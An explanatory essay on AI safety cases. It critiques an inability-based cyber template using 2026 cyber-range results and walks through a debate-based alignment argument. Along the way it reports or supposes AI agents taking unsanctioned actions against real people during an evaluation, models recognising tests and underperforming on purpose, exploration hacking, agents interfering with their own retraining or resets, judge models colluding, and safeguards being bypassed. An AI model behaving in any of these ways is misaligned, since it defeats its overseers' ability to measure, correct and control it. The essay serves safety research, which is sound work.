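How hard testers should try to get the model to succeed depends on the attacker. For a sophisticated attacker, they should use the best methods known, including fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of completed tasks. They should keep adjusting these methods until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. As evidence, a developer can submit records of the process for independent review, show that it followed outside guidelines, or commission an audit of its management. It can also watch public leaderboards for new techniques. The defeaters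 are that some people will keep their improvements secret and that a hostile state may have better training data than the testers. To allow for both, the template recommends conservative thresholds, so that a moderate improvement after release would not make the model dangerous.

According to the template, limited elicitation may be enough for less skilled attackers. This conflicts with the easiest-first rule. Suppose a developer tests the model the way an amateur would use it and finds that it cannot help with simple attacks. That result is weak evidence about what a professional could get out of the same model with better tools, so it cannot cover the harder risk models. To use the rule safely, the developer would have to test the easiest attacks with the strongest elicitation.

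A low score also isn't evidence of inability if the model refused to hack, because an inability argument has to hold even without safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers a version without safety training and letting them fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access.

Guidance on good testing is more detailed now than it was in 2024. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries (including Britain) and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guidance recommends using 70–80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings and keeping the rest for the final test. According to the guidance, reporting results on the same tasks used for tuning is among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also recommends reporting the uncertainty in every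 score and reading transcripts to find out why a model failed. But it doesn't cover human uplift studies or the special problems of testing agents, and the cyber template depends on both kinds of testing. A developer who had followed the guidance fully would still have to justify those parts of its testing in some other way.

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, mainly because of evidence from fine-tuning. If a model still fails after testers train it on worked solutions, it most likely lacks the ability, because resisting the training would require a sudden jump in ability. To look for such jumps, they suggest tracking how performance grows from one model to the next. They concede that fine-tuning can fail for other reasons, such as examples that use a method unsuited to the model. Two years later, the International Network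 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warned that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and may notice this without ever mentioning it.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 50 capture-the-flag exercises, half on finding flaws and half on exploiting them, and combines the results into one score for simplicity. The figures are invented.

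| Who attempts the exercises | Solved, out of 50 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-experts without AI, on average | 10 | 20% |
| Cybersecurity apprentices without AI, on average | 25 | 50% |
| The model, working alone with occasional hints | 14 | 28% |

The developer sets the threshold halfway between the two groups of people, at 35%. This is stricter than the template's example, which sets it at the apprentice's score. The model scores 28%, so it passes under either threshold.

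It passes, but the result is less certain than it looks. If the 50 exercises are a sample of all those the developer might have used, a 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from about 16% to 40%. That range includes the 35% threshold, though not the apprentice's 50%. With 500 exercises and the same score, the interval would shrink to between 24% and 32%, and the developer could say with some confidence that the model was below the threshold.

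The score also doesn't directly measure uplift. If the model's 14 exercises don't overlap with the 10 that the non-expert can solve, the two together can solve 24, well above the threshold and one fewer than the apprentice solves. If the 14 include all 10, the total is only 14. People and models working together may also solve exercises that neither could solve alone. The developer needs a human uplift study to find out how many exercises they can actually solve together.

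The combined score could hide a problem too. The model might have solved 12 of the 25 finding exercises but only 2 of the 25 exploiting ones. It would then be about as good as an apprentice at finding flaws, so it might be very useful to an attacker who could already exploit them.

The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. US AISI and UK AISI counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would be counted as solving the task about 65% of the time. The developer therefore has to decide how many attempts a real attacker would get, and score the human volunteers comparably.

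Even if the developer solves these problems, the 28% score supports the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk only if all ten claims below are true.

| Claim | One way it could be false in the example |
|---|---|
| The developer would stop a novel attack in time. | The attack does its damage in two days, and the developer takes seven to respond. |
| The developer tested the easiest risk models that matter. | Attacks on small businesses need less skill and do unacceptable harm. |
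| The exercises are good stand-ins for real attacks. | The model is much better with the kinds of software that real companies use. |
| The threshold is in the right place. | The volunteers were unusually skilled, and a typical apprentice scores 30%. |
| Nothing else about the exercises matters. | Fifty exercises are too few to tell 28% from 35%. |
| The test set-ups cover the ways attackers would use the model. | Attackers run several copies as a team, and the developer tested only one. |
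| The reported score is correct. | The marking software rejected five right answers. |
| The testers tried hard enough. | The model scores 45% with better tools. |
| The model did not do badly on purpose. | It scores 60% when nothing suggests that it is being tested. |
| Nothing else lowered the score. | A faulty set-up was running a degraded version of the model. |

### How the doubts add up

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false. They recognize that a developer would be more confident in some claims than in others, and suggest that future work assign a probability to each claim and carry it up through the argument.

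Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each of the ten claims in the table, and that the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true wouldn't change the developer's confidence in the others. The probability that all ten are true is then 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A reader who checked the claims one by one would find each convincing, yet there would be about a 40% chance that at least one was false. To be 95% sure of all ten, the developer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each.

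The claims are unlikely to be independent. A team in a hurry might choose poor exercises, set a careless threshold and do too little elicitation. When doubts overlap like this, the chance that every claim is true is higher than 60%, and it could in principle be as high as 95%. If no two claims could be false at the same time, it would fall to 50%. These figures measure how far a reader can rely on the argument. They are not the probability that the model is safe, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety fails.

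Barrett and colleagues did similar calculations for their seven-day response plan. The plan had seven components, counting side-claims, and to be 95% sure of the whole plan they needed to be about 99.3% sure of each. They doubted that anyone could be that sure of claims about future events, such as whether managers would switch off a profitable model. With more modest figures, between 60% and 90% for the three main claims, their confidence in the plan was about 20% when they multiplied the probabilities and zero when they used a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. Adding doubts gives the exact answer only if no two of them can be true together, not when they are independent, as the paper says.

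They also tried to estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. They told 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to each play an expert such as an economist or policy analyst, and averaged the answers over several rounds. Seven defeaters came out between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a scheming model might resist fine-tuning, came out at 19%. Repeating the exercise barely changed the estimates, but copies of one model can agree and still all be wrong. They had first tried the method on 100 forecasting questions and found it better calibrated than an online forecasting community. Those questions had definite answers, though, and it is much less clear how to settle whether "serious attacks may stay undisclosed". They also expected developers to reduce or remove most of the defeaters with further work. The estimates are useful, at most, for deciding which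 doubts to look into first.

Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of methods that put numbers on confidence and only one of whom had a positive view. One difficulty is that the numbers are multiplied together, so a developer who adds an honest extra claim always lowers the total and appears less certain than one who leaves it out. The engineers who devised the method that Barrett's team used recommend it mainly for comparing versions of an argument and finding its weakest parts. A developer could use the template in the same way, which would give it a reason to work on better human baselines, for example, instead of a second review of scores it already trusts.

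### When scores approach the threshold

The AI Security Institute considers the template a good argument for models with low enough abilities, but says that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the threshold. In the invented example, a model that scores 4% would have to do almost nine times better to reach the 35% threshold, so a mediocre prompt or a few badly chosen exercises would probably not change the conclusion. Even if the developer's tests were equally good, the argument would be much weaker for a model that scores 28%, because it would need to improve by only a quarter, and any of several ordinary mistakes could hide that much ability.

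A wide margin also helps because nobody can be sure that a list of risk models or set-ups is complete, a problem that Goemans and colleagues call perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. If the AI model fails nearly every task, an item missing from the list is less likely to matter. As the margin shrinks, the developer has to rely more on the side-claims about completeness, two of which are unsupported assumptions.

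The AI Security Institute says that even developers who argue from safeguards will usually need some claims about inability. For example, a developer who relies on safeguards against human misuse still has to show that the model itself is too weak to cause harm intentionally. The institute published this advice when the best models still failed most apprentice-level exercises. By April 2026, it had tested a model that solved 73% of its expert-level exercises.

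## Whether the cyber premises still hold for the models of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, achieved that 73% score. No model had completed any of the institute's expert-level exercises before April 2025. In the template's main example, a model is too capable once it raises a non-expert to the level of an apprentice. The institute's expert tier is two levels above apprentice, so this model's results on the exercises could no longer be used as evidence of inability.

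### From single exercises to whole attacks

The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. These tests address an objection a developer could still raise, that the exercises test one skill at a time. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that ends in complete takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

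At first, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a second range centred on industrial equipment. A newer version of the model finished it within weeks, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). The table gives the main results from the three ranges AISI has reported on.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
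| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview, because two equally able models could easily score three and six. Even so, a safety case for the first version would not have covered the second. A developer whose safety case relies on a model's inability has to repeat the tests whenever it trains the model further, even if the name stays the same.

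The first two ranges are small and poorly defended, and in April the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. It then built Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate zones for office work, administration and research, with automated protection on the machines. The security company SpecterOps helped to build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped to review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has no deliberate route for the attacker to find, so a model has to discover its own way to the research systems.

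Two OpenAI models did so in every run they completed. The only incomplete run was GPT-6 Astra's twelfth, which an infrastructure fault cut short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a 75% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about 3% of the time.

The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs. That matters for judging how dangerous the public versions are, but it does not weaken the evidence against an inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards. Other limits of the test matter more: nobody was defending the network while the models worked, the testers had switched off some Windows protections that ran badly on simulated machines, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended.

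A developer could therefore make a narrower claim, that its model cannot defeat a network with a security team watching it. The Zero Energy runs did not test that claim, and in a safety case the developer has to supply the evidence. Narrower claims like this may not hold for long either. The institute reported that two models had broken into a hardened network only eight months after it expressed doubt about whether models could break into well-defended ones.

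The institute also did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, which is what the template is meant to assess. Still, the models received only an objective and worked out the steps themselves. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The template assumes a non-expert with several weeks and $1,000, enough for five such runs, though this attacker would first need the network connection that the testers provided. RAND found that people with no cyber expertise can now solve its exercises with AI agents, which also suggests that lack of skill is no longer much of an obstacle.

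### Tests that the best models have outgrown

Mythos Preview solved the six longest exercises in the institute's main set on every attempt. Each exercise would take an expert eight hours or more, and the institute limited the model to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). The institute keeps this limit to compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute cannot estimate how long a task the best models can handle.

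In their template, Goemans and colleagues discuss prompts, tools and fine-tuning as ways to get the best from a model, but they do not discuss how long it may keep working. On its cyber ranges, the institute allows 100 million tokens, forty times the limit above, and found that performance was still improving at that point. A developer could treat a small token budget as a failure to try hard enough, which the template does cover. But a developer who worked through the template's list of techniques might miss the problem and report that the model was incapable when the test was only too short.

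### Attacks that no person ordered

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that systems capable of attacking on their own "remain speculative at this stage", and left them for later work. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, although the institute found no resulting real-world harm. The incident shows that such behaviour is possible, but the institute warns that its test conditions contributed to it and that it cannot say how likely the same thing is elsewhere.

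The template has no obvious place for this danger, because each of its risk models starts with a human attacker. An agent that exceeds its instructions may be working for someone who intends no harm. The template also informs decisions about deployment, whereas these agents were still being tested. A developer could add "the model itself" to the list of threat actors, but the easiest-first rule would then be much harder to justify, for the reason Barnett and Thiergart gave.

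The template plans for the safety case to be revised when new threats appear, but the incident also suggests that revisions could come too late. AISI had accepted the risks of its test set-up for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Since even a body that specialises in measuring cyber abilities was late, a company under commercial pressure could be too. News that should prompt a revision is now frequent. After the Zero Energy runs, for example, the National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

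In September 2026, attacks had not yet risen to match the record rate of software fixes (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new capability. Much of this increase would not count as uplift under the template, so the broader definition that Goemans and colleagues asked for looks more urgent than it did in 2024.

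### Models that may recognise a test

Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could deliberately do badly in tests, and considered the problem less relevant to a safety case that dealt only with human misuse. Testers in 2026 have to allow for models that consider whether they are being tested. In April the AI Security Institute described an experiment in which it asked an AI agent to explore a sealed test environment. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and pieced together a timeline of the institute's research. Because the testers had told it to investigate, the experiment shows what an agent can find out, but not how often one would look unprompted. The institute has mixed evidence from the July incident and cannot yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

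To fail a test on purpose, a model must recognise the test, have a reason to fail it, and be skilled enough to fail convincingly. None of the 2026 cyber results shows a model doing this. In July the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations, but cheating usually makes a model look more capable, which is the safer error for an inability argument. The institute has taken deliberate underperformance seriously enough to study ten methods for detecting it, and published the study in December 2025.

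Doubts about deliberate failure apply only to low scores. They don't apply to the Astra models on Zero Energy, because those models succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. There is no sign that it failed on purpose, but a developer citing those failures as proof of inability would have to argue that it did not. The premise has therefore become least secure for the models that might still pass the template.

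### Which systems an inability case can still cover

Inability remains a reasonable argument for models far below the threshold, including small models, specialised models with little ability to write or run code, and older general-purpose models. GPT-4o solved none of the apprentice-level tasks in the joint British and American tests of 2024, so it is a plausible candidate, provided that its developer repeats the tests with modern tools.

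Developers of open-weight models need inability arguments more than other developers do, because anyone can download the models and strip out their safeguards. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through The Last Ones on average, so its developer could still have argued that summer that the model was unable to complete the attack.

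Within weeks, that argument could not be made for the next leading model, Kimi K3, another Chinese model whose developer had said it would release the weights at the end of July. According to NIST, the American standards agency, Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. This shows how quickly a claim about the best open-weight model can go out of date. It does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company, because the range has a planted route and no defenders.

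A low price also makes a record of failures less reassuring. AISI estimated that a full-length range run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.6. At that price the template's attacker could afford more than 800 runs. A model with a 1% chance of success per run would fail ten test runs in a row about 90% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 800 independent runs. This arithmetic overstates the danger, because a real target might notice hundreds of attempts and repeated runs may fail for the same reason. Even so, ten failures by a cheap model are weak evidence that it cannot do the task. The developer of an open-weight model also has to consider what people will build around it later, which is why Goemans and colleagues asked for more foresight with such models.

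Developers of frontier models have to argue from safeguards and monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, made a related argument about losing control of AI systems in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It holds that tests before release are still necessary but can no longer be the main means of control, and recommends staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. These measures depend on premises that may fail too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated way to get past the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems. A developer who replaces an inability argument with a safeguards argument must therefore answer at least one serious defeater from the start.

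### Whether writing the premise down gave any warning

The AI Security Institute anticipated this kind of failure. In August 2024 it treated capability tests as enough only while models stayed weak. That November it warned that scores near the threshold would raise more doubts about whether the tests measured the right abilities, whether a model could be dangerous below the threshold, and whether it might be doing badly on purpose. The institute was already working on safety cases for models that would need safeguards and for models that might try to subvert them.

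The institute was much worse at predicting when the failure would come. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute had also expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

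The template covers only whether a model is below the threshold today. A developer could add an estimate of how long its successors are likely to stay below it. If the dangerous tasks are eight times as long as those the current model can manage, the length it can manage has to double three times to reach them. That would take two years at the November rate and 14 months at the February rate. Both estimates would have been too long, but either would have given the developer a date by which to have a safeguards argument ready.

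The template also did little to detect the failure. The institute had tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023 and would have found the same results without it. Its April report on Mythos Preview does not mention the template or which of the template's claims no longer hold. Writing the premise down was more useful for working out what followed from its failure. In a completed template, a developer could see that the claim about scores had become false and that the conclusion depended on it, so no extra review of the test procedure could repair the argument. A company that had never spelled out its reasoning could more easily have kept publishing test results as reassurance after they stopped being evidence of safety. For a frontier model, the template now works best as a trigger for the developer to give readers a different argument once the model passes the exercises.

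## The debate-based alignment sketch, step by step

In the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues base the argument for safety on how the developer trains the model. The danger they consider is that their hypothetical research agent might sabotage the company's work, for instance by faking results. The developer trains the agent through debates that should reward honest answers, keeps training it while it works, and uses it only where a single error can do little harm. To show that this is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

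1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, a state in which neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, written ε′ (epsilon prime).
3. While the agent is at work, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

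Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an agent that makes an innocent mistake counts as dishonest. This definition makes honesty easier to measure, but it is stricter than the usual one.

### The research agent and its training

The company runs two copies of the system. The first, the oracle, cannot run code. It discusses research plans with staff, who log and monitor the conversations. The second, the agent, works in the sealed datacentre and can use the machines there as it likes until the developers reset them. Both deal only with factual questions about AI research, such as which design works best for a piece of software, and not questions of value. The sketch covers only the agent. A full case would need a similar argument for the oracle, which might manipulate or blackmail staff, and another that the two copies are no more dangerous together than apart.

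In debate training, two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and the developer rewards the debaters accordingly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater works through the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check a version number instead of reading the whole change.

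The hope is that a false answer has a weak point somewhere and that an opponent trained to win will steer the debate towards it. People could not judge every debate in a long training run, so in the sketch, a model that simulates human judgement decides most of them.

### Reaching the equilibrium

To support the claim about equilibrium, the developer first needs a mathematical proof that good enough debaters can exist without unlimited computing power. They then show that training has settled by pointing to diminishing returns from further training and answers that look roughly reasonable.

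A model can also settle into mediocre play, so the developer has to argue that its play is close to the best available. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that ordinary training can find such play in a realistic time. That evidence comes from a result about much simpler games, whose strategies fit into a table. Their main worry here is that models learn a great deal by absorbing patterns from examples, and turning that knowledge into explicit arguments might take enormous chains of reasoning.

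The next step is the claim that the main remaining danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might withhold a decisive counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box for this step blank and call the claim "mostly a hunch". They list two other ways training could fail. It might get stuck on a poor solution for ordinary technical reasons, which they have no good evidence against. The model might also use its knowledge of the training process to manipulate it, which they rule out by assuming that the model is not extremely superhuman.

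Finally, the developer needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model has not passed up strategies that would have earned it high reward. Nobody knows how to get a robust one. Buhl and colleagues offer several ideas:

- The developer freezes one debater and trains the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not hiding a weakness.
- The developer has a trusted model write many answers to each question and picks the best. The improvement shows roughly how much the agent should have gained from exploring.
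- The developer deliberately trains other models to hold back, and uses them to find out which training methods overcome the resistance.

The debate-based alignment sketch says the developer will very likely also need new methods for examining the inside of the model. The freezing test alone could look reassuring even if both debaters were avoiding the same argument, which might happen because they are versions of the same system.

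Buhl and colleagues see a large advantage in stating the problem this way, because the developer only has to show that the model is not giving up reward, and does not have to define or detect scheming. A commenter on the forum version, posted by UK AISI, thought that this moved the difficulty without reducing it. In the commenter's view, a complete guarantee would have to make the model reveal anything it knows that people could check, such as a password too hard to find by trial and error, and that is nearly as hard as aligning the model in the first place. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so a developer would never see a clear point at which to stop. But the commenter thought that handling particular cases at particular levels of ability was quite feasible. A partial solution might be enough for the sketch, since it assumes a system only slightly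 better than people, but the developer would still have to show that the agent was within the range the solution covers.

### Obfuscated arguments

Even perfect play in the debate game is useless if a dishonest debater can win. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the output of an imaginary procedure called M. M would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge settle every branch, which would be far too much work to do in practice. A debate follows a single path through the same tree, much as one game of Go between strong players gives some evidence of who is better without covering every possible move. The developer has to show that the agent's answers match M's, apart from small deviations, and that M's answers would be mostly true even with those deviations.

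The main threat to the match with M is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with prime numbers. A computer can quickly tell that a very large number is not prime, but it may have no practical way to find the factors. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert of each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false but cannot tell which. In older forms of debate the opponent had to pick the false one, and would usually pick wrong and lose. Obfuscated arguments have also appeared in experiments with real debaters.

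Buhl and colleagues' sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, a remedy that was unpublished at the time. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that the figure is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average gain of zero. The prover therefore cannot gain from a flaw that it cannot locate itself, and under this protocol the estimator wins a debate in which neither side can find the flaw.

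### Stability, the shape of arguments and the judges

However, the remedy also lets an estimator defeat a true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its subclaims, if small doubts about the parts add up to a large doubt about the whole. The protocol therefore gives useful answers only to questions with a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly.

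Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a stability number. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, and the stability number is 4, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. In their example, the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the stability number is 4. An argument with 50 steps, all of which must hold, has a stability number of 50. Debate of this kind therefore suits claims that rest on many independent pieces of evidence better than long chains of reasoning, and AI research involves both.

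Buhl and colleagues did not know how to show that the questions their agent would face have stable arguments, so they left this evidence box blank too. They point out that the gap affects usefulness more than safety, because prover-estimator debate returns no answer when an argument is unstable, rather than a false one. A developer could not rely heavily on this point, though, because a company whose agent often declined to answer would be tempted to switch to a less cautious method.

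The structure of the arguments raises two worries. First, some truths may be hard to argue for step by step. For example, an experienced researcher may rightly sense that a project will fail without being able to prove it. Second, a debater may be able to argue well for something false, for example by using a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next. A judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the switch. Other forms of debate penalise such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

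The developer also has to rely on the human judges. Random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, so Buhl and colleagues worry about systematic ones, such as a bias that a debater can learn to exploit. A developer could hold trial debates on mathematical questions and compare the verdicts with the right answers, but people may judge less well where answers can't be checked. The developer could look for known biases there, though people may also have unknown ones. Nobody knows how low the error rate needs to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

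The model that simulates the judges is a further risk because it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether it is capable of such deception. This puts an inability argument inside an alignment argument, and it will weaken as judge models improve, just as the cyber template did. They acknowledge that this approach may not work for capable judges, and hope that the measures used to keep the agent honest would also work on the judge.

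A second forum commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would settle on honesty, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead. A co-author of the sketch was also unsure, but thought that debates that narrow to a single subclaim make manipulation riskier for the debater, who can lose on one bad move and cannot hide it among many others. Another commenter worried that debaters would lead judges into questions so unfamiliar that human judgement breaks down. Irving answered that a protocol might detect this and report uncertainty. He accepted that if this happened too often, the method could not compete with less careful ones.

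### Keeping the error rate down at work

An agent that was honest in training may not stay honest, either because its work differs from its training or because it was only pretending. Buhl and colleagues address both by training the agent throughout deployment. Each action is followed by a debate, for example on whether it was the right next step, and the developer regularly retrains the agent on the results. The agent therefore faces the same pressure to be honest in deployment as it did in initial training.

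The evidence for this claim is mostly about engineering. The developer has to show that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the model. The agent might also interfere with its retraining, since it has free use of the datacentre where this takes place. Buhl and colleagues mention this risk in a footnote, and one of them conceded in the forum discussion that the sketch should have given more weight to the chance that the set-up would fail. Retraining also happens only after the agent has acted, so it helps only if the company can tolerate the errors already made.

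### How much error the setting can tolerate

Buhl and colleagues take their definition of a low-stakes setting from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If ρ (rho) is the most value a single decision can lose, and k is the number of decisions the agent makes before the developer retrains it, the setting is low-stakes when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. For example, if a bad decision can waste at most £500 of computing time and the developer retrains the agent after every 100 decisions, the agent can waste at most £50,000 before it is corrected, which a large company could easily afford. If a single decision could let the agent escape onto the internet, ρ would be enormous and no realistic retraining schedule would make ρk small.

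They also suggest how a more exact version of the argument might end. It would put a limit on regret, which is the total value lost compared with a perfectly aligned system:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here T is the total number of decisions, ε′ is the error fraction from the claim about honest equilibria, and O means "at most some constant times". The first term, ρk√T, covers the mistakes that retraining corrects. It grows with the square root of T, so its contribution to the loss per decision shrinks as the agent makes more decisions. The second term, ρε′T, covers the errors that debate never catches. It grows in proportion to T, so it adds an average loss of ρε′ per decision however long the agent works. If k is 10 and ε′ is 0.001, the two terms are equal after 100 million decisions, ignoring the unknown constants. From then on, more retraining would make little difference to the total loss.

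In the simpler version of the argument, the developer counts bad actions. Buhl and colleagues say the agent could do harm by writing false research papers, smuggling out malicious code with its results, or escaping from the datacentre, but they work through only the first. The developer estimates Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could produce a harmful false paper, and then shows that the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one run. Since nobody can tell which errors the debates will miss, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. They say this makes their argument somewhat like a control argument, such as the one in the sketch written with Redwood Research.

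Suppose that Z is 10 and that the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run. These figures are invented.

| Assumption about the errors | Average errors per run | Chance of ten or more in a run |
|---|---|---|
| ε is 0.001, and errors are independent | 2 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| ε is 0.01, and errors are independent | 20 | More than 99% |
| ε is 0.001 with 95% confidence and otherwise 0.01, and errors are independent | 2.9 | About 5% |
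| ε is 0.001, and the agent saves its errors for one run in five | 2 | 20% |

If errors are independent, a tenfold increase in the error rate turns a remote danger into a near certainty. A developer who is only 95% sure of the lower rate faces a risk of about 5%, nearly all of it from the chance that the rate is wrong. The accuracy of the earlier claims therefore matters much more than the calculation.

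In the last row, the agent can choose when to make its errors. It works perfectly for four runs and makes ten errors in the fifth. Its average is still two errors per run, which is within the agreed limit, but the chance of sabotage in any one run is about 4,000 times higher than if the errors were independent. UK AISI's alignment team writes more generally in its research agenda that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, while the worst case for safety is a model that controls when they occur.

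Errors could also cluster without any plan. The errors that survive training are the ones the judges miss, and many of them may come from the same blind spot. If judges tend to overlook a certain statistical trick, an agent that uses it once is likely to use it again. Blind spots could also weaken the extra check on finished papers, in which a version of the model debates each paper several times and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, only one in a thousand would pass three. But if it passes the first because of a blind spot, it will probably pass the others.

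The developers reset the datacentre after each run so that errors cannot build up between runs. Buhl and colleagues recognise that this might not be enough. The agent might interfere with the reset, or separate runs might follow the same plan without communicating because they all use the same model. Continued training could also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer than Z bad actions. And it might mislead people gradually, with statements that are each true. Pfau gives the example of a model whose every answer looks reasonable but which always steers researchers away from one promising line of work. The team's proposed remedy, unexploitable search, was still only an idea in 2025. It would make the model choose at random among equally good answers so that it could not favour the ones that served a hidden aim.

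One author called the low-stakes claim the weakest part of the sketch and explained that they had spent less time on it because they hoped to move on to high-stakes settings. The argument would need substantial changes in those settings, since one error could be a disaster and retraining would come too late. One idea is to have the agent propose many actions and hold the debates before it takes any of them.

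### From the gaps to a research programme

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". They think the individual methods can improve step by step, but they do not claim that all the gaps can be filled. They also think a developer could combine the argument with others, such as tests of how the agent behaves when it has a chance to cheat.

The research agenda that grew out of the sketch aims for what the alignment team calls asymptotic guarantees, proofs that a training method will produce a system with some desired property given enough data, training time and model capacity. Pfau thinks it is too hard to prove mathematically that a particular model will never misbehave, and describes asymptotic guarantees as a middle way between such a proof and testing models and hoping for the best. The developer still has to show that the real training run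 came close enough to the ideal one.

The team wanted researchers to test whether obfuscated arguments and instability cause problems in real debates, and to train models that deliberately hold back so that others could test remedies. It also wanted theoretical work on a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, and on forms of debate that still work when judges are wrong about an unknown share of questions.

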